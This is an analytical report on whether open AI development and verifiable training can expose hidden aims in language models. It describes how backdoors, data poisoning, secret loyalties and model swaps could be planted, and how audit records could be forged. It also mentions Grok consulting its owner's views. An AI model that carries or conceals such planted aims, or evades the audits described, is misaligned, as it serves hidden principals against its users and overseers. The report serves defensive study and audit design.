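# Transparency and open development as safeguards against hidden aims in AI systems

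## The claim that openness prevents hidden aims

Open development of artificial intelligence (AI) means publishing the work on a system as it happens, including plans, experiments and failures, and letting outsiders contribute. Its supporters often defend it on grounds of cost and access, but also on grounds of trust. Governments, firms and individuals increasingly take advice from AI systems built by others, and they cannot easily tell whose interests the advice serves. A system has a hidden aim when it serves the purposes of its developer, a state or an intruder without its users' knowledge. Many people believe that a system cannot have a hidden aim if it is built in the open, with its algorithms and stages of development published and several countries taking part.

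In October 2023, more than 1,800 people, including the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which states that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a later meeting of about 45 specialists, argues that open weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does), shared tools and public governance help by letting independent people examine a model and giving more than one culture a say in overseeing it.

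Governments have since begun to support open AI. Earlier AI summits had treated open-source AI as a security risk. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, it became central to the debate about national sovereignty, according to Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That September, Xi Jinping proposed that the BRICS+ states pool computing power and share open models.

The strongest version of the claim has two parts, each of which covers a weakness in the other. The first concerns publication. A hidden aim has to enter a system through data, code or instructions, and whoever puts it there is likely to leave traces. If the project publishes all of that material, anyone with a reason to look for the traces, including rivals, can do so. The files also remain available, so the culprit has to evade search methods invented years later as well as those that exist now.

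Publication alone, however, leaves the decisions with whoever runs the project. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, acknowledges that the institution that makes a model with open weights typically still chooses its training data and objectives. To address this, the coalition announced Project Tapestry in April 2026, a platform on which institutions in many countries are to train a common model under a board drawn from the main contributors. A partner that wanted to steer the model toward its own aims would have to deceive or persuade the others. Collaboration at this scale has a precedent in BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 researchers built together. A 2024 essay published by Chatham House, a British policy institute, cites BLOOM and treats central control of AI as a danger in itself, one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had noted earlier.

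Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* (2026) objects to Xi's plan and disputes the idea that partnership dilutes control. It argues that China requires models in its jurisdiction to align with state objectives, and that a group with Beijing as lead partner could not escape that requirement.

### How developers make a language model, and where an aim can enter

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text. They gather much of it from the public internet, then filter it and remove duplicates. Anyone can publish pages online, so anyone can try to get text into the training data. Training examples inserted to plant a behaviour are called poisoned data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek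 R1 learned from it, and users could then get round the model's safety rules. The paper also cites an experiment in which only 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. However, an outsider working this way has little control over whether the text survives the filters or what the model learns from it.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Someone with access to the machines can tamper with the model more directly than by poisoning, by training a doctored model elsewhere and replacing the genuine weights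 with the doctored ones. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap.

Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, and reward or penalise its own attempts. Most of this data comes from private sources, so planting a hidden aim at this stage generally takes an insider. An insider can also be more precise, because they can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less closely than web text. In an experiment for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used this stage to plant hidden aims in a freely downloadable model.

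A finished model is built into a product with content filters, web access and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's message. One sentence in the system prompt can give the model a hidden aim without any training and without leaving a trace in the weights. The provider also keeps changing the system during deployment, so someone can add a hidden aim after the last inspection. Users could introduce one too. A coordinated group could coax slanted answers out of a model and rate them highly, and a developer that trains on user ratings would then reinforce the slant.

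Different organisations often carry out different stages of building and running an AI system. A supplier may take a base model from one country, post-train it in a second and rent servers in a third. One company's promise of openness covers only its own share of the work.

It also matters who plants the hidden aim. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, but they single out company executives for scrutiny because senior people can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Publication brings an honest project help when an outsider poisons it. The claim is harder to defend when the project's own leaders plant the aim, because they also write the published record.

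### Three kinds of hidden aim

Banerjee and Aarne classify what an attacker can plant in a model by how hard it is to find. Systematic bias is the easiest to find. For example, if a homework helper takes one government's side whenever a pupil asks about a disputed border, a tester can expose the bias by asking many such questions. Agreeing on what the neutral answer would have been is harder. Removing the bias without damaging the model is harder still, because nobody can easily trace it to particular training examples.

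A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a translation tool might translate contracts faithfully unless the text contains a certain company's name, in which case it softens the penalty clauses. Testers who don't try that name will see only faithful translations. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking on the battlefield.

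Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalty the most serious of the three. It is a planted tendency to covertly advance the interests of one party, the principal, while the model otherwise behaves normally, and it needs no fixed cue. For example, an office assistant loyal to a software vendor might move the vendor's offer to the top of the inbox one week, and the next week book a competitor's demonstration for the afternoon before a public holiday. Either act on its own could be chance. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme in this way, but expected that models might acquire them in the near future.

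There is no sharp boundary between a backdoor and a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) places cases along two dimensions: how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour, and how freely the model chooses what to do. A password that produces one fixed output is at the narrow end of both. Lamerton and Roger's experimental models are in between, since they favoured one politician, and only with users who already held extreme views. Banerjee and Aarne add that the same poisoning technique that gives today's model a crude bias might give a more capable one a secret loyalty, so inspecting the training data alone may not show which kind of aim will result.

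Some cases don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its origins. If that account is right, nobody planted the behavior, and a search of the training data for planted material would have found nothing.

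Openness is meant to turn secret loyalties into overt ones, to use the terms of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). Public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to address a loyalty that a developer states in a public document, but they cannot address one that nobody has noticed.

### Why reading weights differs from reading source code

The claim is persuasive largely because of open-source software, where publication does show what a program will do. If the makers of an ordinary program that scores bids for a public contract want to favour suppliers from country A, the source code (the text the programmers wrote) has to contain something like "if the supplier is from A, add five points". A reader who knows the programming language can find the line, see when it applies and delete it. Skilled programmers can disguise such a line, but the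 rule is still in text that people wrote and can read.

A language model has no such line. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and f is a fixed, simple function. Training sets the weights, rather than a programmer. The larger version of Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, has 70 billion of them. Someone who read one per second without stopping would need about 2,200 years and would learn nothing from it, because a single weight of 0.0137 means nothing apart from all the others. A preference for country A would be spread across very many weights, most of which are also used for unrelated tasks.

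Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase to say that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Their weights are partly readable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million patterns corresponding to human concepts inside one mid-sized commercial model. He estimates that even a small model may hold a billion or more, so the researchers had mapped only a small fraction. Still, an inspector with the weights has far more to work with than one who can only question the model.

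Publishing "the algorithms" can mislead people about whether a model has hidden aims. The code that trains a model is ordinary source code, and anyone competent can check it. But it specifies how the model learns, and it could be identical whether or not the training data favoured one country.

### Five conditions

Openness can rule out a hidden aim only if five conditions are met: the published record is complete, the record is true, a planted aim would be detectable in it, the system in use is the published one, and someone can act on what inspectors find. The published record is everything a project discloses about how it made the system. If any condition is not met, openness no longer rules out a hidden aim, though this is not evidence that one exists.

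In a hypothetical case, a transport ministry uses an advisory model to compare bids for railway signalling. Six countries built the model together in the open. One of them, country A, has a large signalling industry, and someone there wants the model to slightly exaggerate the faults in competitors' bids.

Suppose first that the record is incomplete. Projects that call themselves open publish very different amounts, and some publish nearly everything. EPFL's *Apertus* (2025) lists the data, training code, weights and intermediate versions among the Swiss team's releases. The six countries published almost as much. They held back only a few thousand post-training examples on public procurement, which a contractor in country A had supplied under a confidentiality clause, and those examples introduced the hidden aim. Volunteers could search the published data for years and find nothing wrong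 with it, because the examples responsible were never published.

Alternatively, suppose the consortium published the contractor's examples, but an engineer first replaced the tainted ones in the public copy with harmless ones. The record would then have no gaps but describe a training run that never took place. Outsiders would have to recompute at least part of the training and compare results to expose the substitution. Few would have the computing power to repeat all of it. Apertus and related research, for example, had an allocation of over 10 million chip-hours on a national supercomputer.

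Inspectors can miss a hidden aim even when the training record is complete and honest. In this version, the public data contains all the tainted examples, but they are 250 tender assessments that read like any others, in a collection as large as the 15 trillion word fragments used to train Apertus. Testing the finished model may not help, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly missed the planted loyalty when they could only question the model. If researchers ever learn to read aims reliably from a model's weights, the completeness and honesty of the record will matter much less, because inspectors could examine the model itself.

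The published model may, however, have nothing wrong with it. The ministry's officials use it through a browser, and a hosting company runs it for them. That company may have fine-tuned its own copy, or added a sentence to the system prompt about giving due weight to "proven suppliers". Either change could affect the tender, and even a correct audit of the published weights would not detect it.

Finally, suppose the record is complete and true, the ministry runs exactly the published model, and a doctoral student finds the tilt and posts the proof. The consortium's statutes require a unanimous vote for a new version, and country A votes against it. The ministry has no staff who could retrain the model, and its rules require it to use the consortium's current release until the tender closes. Others can keep using the copies they downloaded for as long as they like, since no one can recall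 open weights after release. Specialists now know about the aim, but the ministry's next signalling contract still goes to country A.

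## What open AI projects publish

To judge whether a project's record is complete, an inspector needs a list of what it should contain. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) provides one, drawn up after a meeting of more than 40 specialists. It sorts the parts of a model into datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the pretraining text, the worked examples and preference ratings for post-training, and the testing material. The code includes the programs that filter the data and those that train the model. The weights include checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. The finished product also has parts outside the model, such as the system prompt, the user interface and the chips.

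A developer can publish or withhold each of these parts separately. In practice, projects fall into roughly five degrees of openness.

| Degree | What an outsider can check | What stays unseen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through a company's interface | Answers to chosen questions | Weights, data, code, often the system prompt | ChatGPT |
| Open weights | Behaviour and internal activity of a fixed copy | Training data, often the training code | Kimi K3, DeepSeek R1 |
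| Fully open model | Data, code and weights side by side | Most failed experiments and the reasons for choices | Apertus, OLMo |
| Open development | Plans, changes and failures as they happen | Whatever the team does off the record | Marin |
| Auditable training | Whether recomputed steps match the record | Planted examples that readers of the data overlook | Open-1B |

Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's model may still expose a systematic bias, but the company can change the model or its system prompt between tests. A tester who gets a different answer a week later can't tell whether the system changed or the same system gave a different answer by chance.

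A downloaded copy of a model doesn't change, so inspectors with open weights can repeat a test exactly and examine what happens inside the model. But they still have to guess how the model came to behave as it does. Smith, Patel and colleagues note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) that users found DeepSeek's model would not talk about Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek had not published its training data, so nobody outside the company could look up the examples responsible.

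With a fully open model, researchers can try to trace a behaviour to its source by searching the training text for every document on a subject and rerunning the published filters to see what got through. Checkpoints help to show when the behaviour appeared. If one checkpoint lacks a preference and the next has it, the cause probably lies in the data the model saw in between, so the project has to know which data that was. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes training software that can retrieve any batch of training data on demand, even after a run has stopped and restarted.

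A fully open release may still leave out the history of decisions. An inspector might see that the developers doubled one news source's share of the training data, but not who proposed the change or what else they tried. Projects developed in the open publish much of that history before anyone knows how the model will turn out.

The Open-1B project attempts auditable training, which lets outsiders recompute steps of the training run. This helps them check whether the record of the run is accurate, more than whether it is complete. Recomputing is easiest when the same data and settings always produce the same weights. Kilaru and Hall report that Marin's first model, which has 8 billion weights, stayed bit-for-bit reproducible when machines dropped out and training resumed elsewhere.

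### How Marin develops models in public

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin, an open-model effort, at Stanford University in 2024. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper from a different effort, cites Marin's own description of what it shares: all discussions, code and weights, the sources of all its data, and the results of failed as well as successful experiments.

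An experiment in Marin, an open AI project, begins as a public issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, where the person proposing it describes what they want to test. Under Marin's rules, the issue should give enough context for someone who has built language models elsewhere to follow. A contributor then writes the experiment as code, and others review the code before it runs. During the run, a public page shows measurements such as the model's error. Afterwards, the team records a conclusion.

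Many of the conclusions are dull, which is a good sign in a record that claims to be complete. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists "No major improvement compared to control" as the result of a test of whether reformatting Wikipedia articles would improve a model. In another early experiment, the team tested z-loss, a penalty that stops a model's raw output scores from growing too large, and adopted it after finding it harmless. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that when the team tried leaving it out in 2026, long training runs became unstable. Readers can use both tests to trace why the setting is there. An inspector can look for a similar record behind a dataset, and ask questions if there isn't one.

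Marin also announces in advance how well its large models should perform. The measure is called loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In spring 2026 the Marin team launched a model with 129 billion weights and published an expected loss of 2.252, according to Liang (2026) in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Loss is the average of −ln p over the word fragments in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.252 means the model gave the right fragment a probability of about 10.5%, as a geometric average. The result came within 1% of the forecast, as Hall reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

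In August the team began a much larger run, training a model with 535 billion weights on 18 trillion fragments of text. The public forecast for it was based on runs about 300 times smaller. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026. Dial's chart shows several changes made during the run, including an update to the data mixture, so a published recipe that described only the starting mixture would have been incomplete.

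Outsiders have already used the live record to test Marin's predictions. Li and Liu (2026, *Meta Models*) fixed their forecast on 25 August, when the run was less than 4% complete, and by 24 September they could compare it with 14 later measurements. Their forecast was off by 0.022 on average, and Marin's official formula by 0.058. Li and Liu had the advantage of early readings from the run itself, while Marin's formula was based only on smaller models. Without those readings, their error rose to 0.079.

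An accurate forecast is good evidence that the engineers understood their run and that it involved no drastic undisclosed change. It is much weaker evidence against a hidden aim, because it concerns average performance on a separate set of texts. If someone slipped 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 fragments each into the 18 trillion, they would make up about one part in 72 million. A forecast that was off by 1% could not rule out far larger changes than that.

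Marin's record also has limits. The project released the data itself for its first models, but Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) lists a "data recipe" alongside weights, checkpoints and code in its summary of what Marin provides. A recipe describes where to get the text and how to process it. Web pages change and disappear, so someone who follows the recipe two years later may get slightly different text, and the missing pages could include poisoned ones.

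Post-training is harder to document than pretraining, and *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) compares it to a hedge maze. Marin's team made over 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights, and published a map linking each version to its data, code and design decisions. The released version descends from a family of 14 models connected by 15 steps, some of which merged models. An inspector who found a bias in Snowball could test its ancestors to find where the bias first appeared.

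Few people have done work of that kind. Outsiders commented on an earlier Marin run when its loss kept jumping, and some told the team it was doomed. But Feuer writes that Snowball was the first model to which researchers from outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed substantially. By then the project had been public for more than a year, and most of the people it attracted had watched without inspecting the work.

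### Apertus, OLMo and the leading open-weight models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the same kinds of material for its OLMo models as the Swiss team does for Apertus, including the data and checkpoints. Ai2 has also released its post-training methods under the name Tülu, and the versions of OLMo that follow instructions draw on them. Inspectors searching the finished record have about as much to work with from Apertus and OLMo as from Marin. But outsiders can also watch Marin's record being written, which makes it harder to tidy up afterwards.

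The strongest downloadable models come with much less. In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models yet. James Landay, the institute's director, says people who download open-weight models still can't see what went into the training or why a model behaves as it does. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and described its training methods but did not release the training data. The Model Openness Framework, a grading scheme from the Linux Foundation, puts R1 in Class III, "Open Model". The framework's top class, "Open Science", also calls for the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it.

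A buyer who insists on a fuller record currently has to accept a weaker model. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. One reason is that little good data is publicly available for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts. Other new laboratories buy this data from brokers who do not allow them to publish it. Marin chose not to use such data, because a project that did would have a gap in its record at the stage where an insider could do most to plant a hidden aim.

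### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has long maintained the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for open-source AI in October 2024. Accounts contradict each other on whether it requires developers to provide access to training data. Weights & Biases' *A New Definition of Open Source AI, with training data included* says it does, while BigDATAwire (2024) reports that it does not.

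The definition's central requirement is for information. Developers must give "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system" for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. They must also release the weights and the complete code for processing the data and training the model. In its answers to common questions, Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* spells out what this means for four classes of data:

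- Developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on.
- For data that the public can inspect but that developers may not be free to redistribute, they must say where to find it.
- For data that others can obtain, including by paying, they must likewise say where.
- Data that they cannot share, such as medical records, they must describe in detail, including how they collected it.

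To meet the definition, a developer must publish any data that can be freely shared, but doesn't have to publish everything.

OSI gives legal reasons for the exception. Privacy law protects patients' records, and some copyright rules let developers train on a text but not republish it. All Things Open cites the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining as an example. If the definition required developers to release every training document, open-source AI would be limited to smaller collections, and hospitals could hardly take part. OSI also argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, since developers who modify a finished model usually start from its weights. Critics reply that the weights are derived from the data and that nobody can fully study or reproduce a model without the data.

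OSI's argument is reasonable for someone adapting a model, but the exception is a serious weakness for someone looking for a hidden aim. In the hypothetical railway case, if the contractor's confidentiality clause counted as a good reason not to share its examples, the consortium would only have to describe them. It could truthfully write that they were several thousand tender assessments by procurement specialists in country A. This would be better than no description, because it might make an alert reader suspicious, but the reader could not check whether the assessments were unfair to foreign bidders.

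OSI also does not inspect AI systems for compliance. While it was drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. OSI says these results are not certifications.

### "Open" as a label

Scholars use "open-washing" to mean marketing a system as open while withholding the parts outsiders would need to examine it. Smith and colleagues warn that a company can gain a good reputation this way without becoming any more accountable. Landay makes a similar complaint about open weights, which he calls "open distribution".

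The companies' own arguments show how the confusion helps them. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) begins with the programmers who in the 1980s let anyone study, modify and improve their software. People who download a model's weights can also modify and improve it, but they cannot study it in the same way, because they have no equivalent of the source code those programmers shared. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) blames self-interest on all sides for keeping the debate shallow.

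Defenders of partial release reply that openness is a matter of degree. In 2026, *Communications of the ACM* published a later version of the framework by Basdevant and colleagues. According to Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, written by one of the framework's co-authors, this version treats openness as a gradient and describes each component separately. A model may have open weights and closed data, or open code and little documentation. The framework deliberately sets no standard for how open a system ought to be. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) replaces the term "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI".

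Listing which components a project publishes is a good alternative to a single test for the word "open", because different components are useful to different people. Weights alone are useful to a hospital that wants to keep patients' data on its own computers, and each further component is useful to somebody. But partial publication may not be enough to rule out a hidden aim, because one small unpublished part can conceal it. The list still helps an inspector see which parts are missing and therefore where an aim could be hidden.

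The number of public models is a poor guide to how much developers disclose. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* counts more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, but cautions that public availability doesn't necessarily mean meaningful openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure by scoring large developers on 100 indicators. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers changed some indicators between editions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

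## Checking that the published training record is true

A training record can have no gaps and still be false, as in the version of the railway case where an engineer replaced the tainted tender assessments in the public copy with harmless ones. To expose the substitution, outsiders would have to show that the published data and code do not produce the published weights.

The obvious way to check a published training record is to repeat the training and compare the results. Programmers do this with ordinary software, rebuilding a program from its source code and checking that it matches the distributed file exactly. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants AI projects to adopt the practice, but notes that even publishing every component in the top class of the Model Openness Framework does not enable others to rebuild identical weights. Cost is one obstacle, and the way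 computers add numbers is another that would remain even if computing were free.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

A computer stores most of the numbers in a model to a limited precision, and rounds each result to the nearest value it can store. In a common 16-bit format, storable values near the top of the range are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, use this format to show that the grouping of a sum can change its result. Let a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

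(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, the computer adds b and c first. The exact answer, −65,503, cannot be stored, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split a long sum among thousands of small units and then combine the partial results. Different types of GPU split the work differently. Badash and colleagues gave two NVIDIA chips the same short calculation, whose exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0.

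Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit carries into later steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained a model on three types of GPU. The results diverged even though every run used the same software version, the same seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices), and the settings meant to make results repeatable. Two models that diverge this way can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular cases.

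When an auditor repeats the training and gets different weights, a dishonest developer can blame rounding, just as an honest one would have to. Auditors could accept any result that comes close enough, but then a cheat only has to stay within the margin. In a 2021 scheme called proof-of-learning, the trainer saved checkpoints, and an auditor retrained short stretches between them and accepted small differences. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed. In one attack, the cheat starts from weights that look random but are already close to those of the model they want to end up with.

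Srivastava and colleagues removed the margin for small models. Their trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and logs which way it rounded whenever a value was nearly halfway between two storable ones, so that the auditor can copy those decisions. With this log, different types of GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, the two compare their results at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on until they reach a single stretch of training. A judge with little computing power can rerun that stretch and see who is lying. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run before the dispute can begin.

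Badash and colleagues wrote a simulator that imitates GPU arithmetic on ordinary processors, without changing or slowing the trainer's run. To build it, they fed carefully chosen inputs to three generations of NVIDIA GPU and worked out how each one groups and rounds numbers. The simulator reproduced every large matrix multiplication they tried, bit for bit. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training, but a full audit would also have to reproduce the remaining operations and the order in which many machines combine their results.

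### Statistical tests and zero-knowledge proofs

Other researchers have tried to avoid repeating the training at all. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, noticed that language models briefly memorise what they have just read. Soon after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than it predicts comparable passages it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure the advantage like this:

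M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen texts) − (loss on d)

If a developer says that a passage was used in training between two checkpoints, the model's memorization of that passage should jump from the first checkpoint to the second. If it doesn't, the developer probably never used the passage. An auditor can run such tests on a sample of the data, and the whole check can take as little as 1.3% of the computing power of the original run.

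The test is good at catching developers who claim data they did not use, but a hidden aim usually involves data that the developer used and did not claim. An auditor can't measure M for a passage that nobody has shown them. Choi and colleagues accept that a check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the method did not reliably detect undeclared additions to training runs.

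Zero-knowledge proofs offer much stronger guarantees. The developer rewrites the training calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that they know numbers satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, without seeing the data or the weights. A project that trains on medical records, for example, could publish a fingerprint of the records and prove that it trained the model on the data matching that fingerprint, without revealing what the records contain.

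*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training deep neural networks, and its successors can handle much larger models but are still slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Those times are for a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. The proofs are slow partly because they need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often about 256 bits wide, while AI chips are built for approximate arithmetic on 8 or 16 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of a model with 7 billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only by working through the layers one at a time.

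Exact arithmetic avoids the rounding problem, but the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang consider this unacceptable for training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), they propose a system that would check the chips' real arithmetic and prove only randomly chosen pieces of it. They estimate that it would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of a large run, whereas an earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge methods at a factor of about 500,000. The system doesn't exist yet. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, and list 13 open problems.

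A developer who alone compiles the record could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never took place. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore let auditors attach their own devices to the network cables between the machines, so that a second party holds a record of the traffic.

### Open-1B: a run that anyone can replay

In *Open-1B* (September 2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues published a language model whose pretraining outsiders can recompute exactly. To make this possible, they removed each source of disagreement from the training.

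They began with the arithmetic, writing a software library, RepOps, that performs every sum in one fixed order on every kind of chip, even where another order would be faster. When chips multiply two numbers and add a third, some round once and others twice, so RepOps makes them all round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. The machines also combine their results in set pairs, following a fixed order that an auditor with one device can imitate.

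The replay also has to read the text in the same order as the original run. Ordinary training software divides documents according to how many processors are working, so a run on 48 GPUs and a replay on one would read them in different orders. Open-1B uses a single numbered sequence of text windows, which depends only on the seed and the list of data files. If there are R processors, processor r takes the windows whose numbers leave a remainder of r when divided by R. Adding processors can change which one reads window 1,000, but not the text in that window or the training step it belongs to.

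Random numbers need similar treatment. A typical generator computes each number from its previous state, and on a GPU the result depends on how its processing units divide the work. Open-1B computes each number from the seed and a position, so the number at position 5,000 is the same on a laptop as on a cluster. The team chose the seed, 42, which leaves open what a dishonest developer might do with that choice.

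At every step the software also computes a hash from inputs that include the step's data, the weights, and the running averages that help set the size of the next adjustment. A hash is a short string that changes completely if even one digit of the input changes. Auditors can compare their own results with the published hashes.

To audit a step, a volunteer loads the state of the model just before it. One computer then does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds up their results in the original order, adjusts the weights and computes the hash. Ordinary processors, consumer GPUs and recent Apple computers can all do this. The hashes have to match exactly, so there is no tolerance within which a developer could hide a change. If every step replays correctly, from the initial weights to the final ones, then the published data and code do produce the published weights, regardless of whether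 the developers are trustworthy or what happened in their data centre.

The model has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion word fragments in 80,957 steps. Training took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each. Technical problems broke the run into seven segments, which let the team compare the hashes of the steps repeated after each restart with those from the first attempt.

Exactness slowed training; ordinary software trains the same model roughly five times as fast on the same six machines. Computing the hashes added about six seconds per step, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of that. To save time, they did most of the calculation in 8-bit arithmetic, which made the model's predictions somewhat worse, and they trained on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used to pretrain a similar-sized OLMo model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests,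 compared with 31.9 for the OLMo model.

A project may be able to avoid most of this overhead by requiring auditors to use the same type of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training repeatable on identical hardware adds only 1.6% to 8.2% overhead, in tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The requirement would exclude volunteers who only have laptops, but that may be acceptable for an international consortium, since each member state could rent a few of the right GPUs.

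The audit of Open-1B has two important gaps. It covers only pretraining, and an insider can plant an aim more precisely in post-training. It also depends on RepOps, a library that Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If such a library secretly made a small extra adjustment to the weights at step 40,000, audit software that used the same library would make the same adjustment and report a perfect match. Auditors could write their own version of the operations to avoid this. They could also repeat some steps with ordinary software, which would reveal any extra adjustment too large to be rounding error.

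There is no sign that RepOps does anything of the kind, but its makers have a stake in the method. They work at Gensyn, a company building a market where anyone can rent out computing power. Gensyn needs a way to check work done by suppliers it does not trust.

### Training Witnesses: checking as the run proceeds

Liu and Sharma wanted a check that requires little work from the developer and almost none from the verifier. In their system, also published in September 2026, a program runs alongside the training on the developer's machines and writes a certificate. Outsiders then check the certificate without retraining anything.

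The certificate is a chain with one record for each training step. A record contains fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after the step, and the running averages. The program signs each record with a secret key that it uses once and then replaces. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove, insert or reorder steps without breaking the chain. The weights at the end of one step must have the same fingerprint as the weights at the start of the next.

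Computing a full cryptographic hash of billions of weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma compress the weights first. The program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random table with far fewer columns and hashes the result. Many different sets of weights could in principle give the same compressed result, but if the compressed version of a row has 20 numbers, any change that leaves all 20 the same must alter at least 21 weights in that row. A tiny edit therefore changes the hash, and spot checks are more likely to find a larger edit designed to leave the hash unchanged, because it alters more weights.

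The program replays some of the steps to check that they used only the declared data, because consistent fingerprints alone can't show this. After it has fixed the fingerprints for a step, it derives a random number from them, and with a probability of 1% it recalculates the step and compares the results. Because the draw comes after the record, the developer can't find out which steps will be checked and cheat only on the others. The developer also can't keep restarting until the draws miss the steps they cheated on, because the verifier registers one attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

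The program also needs a description of an honest training step. It gets this from the compiled code that training software sends to the chips. It also measures the size of that code, because a developer could otherwise hide undeclared training examples in it.

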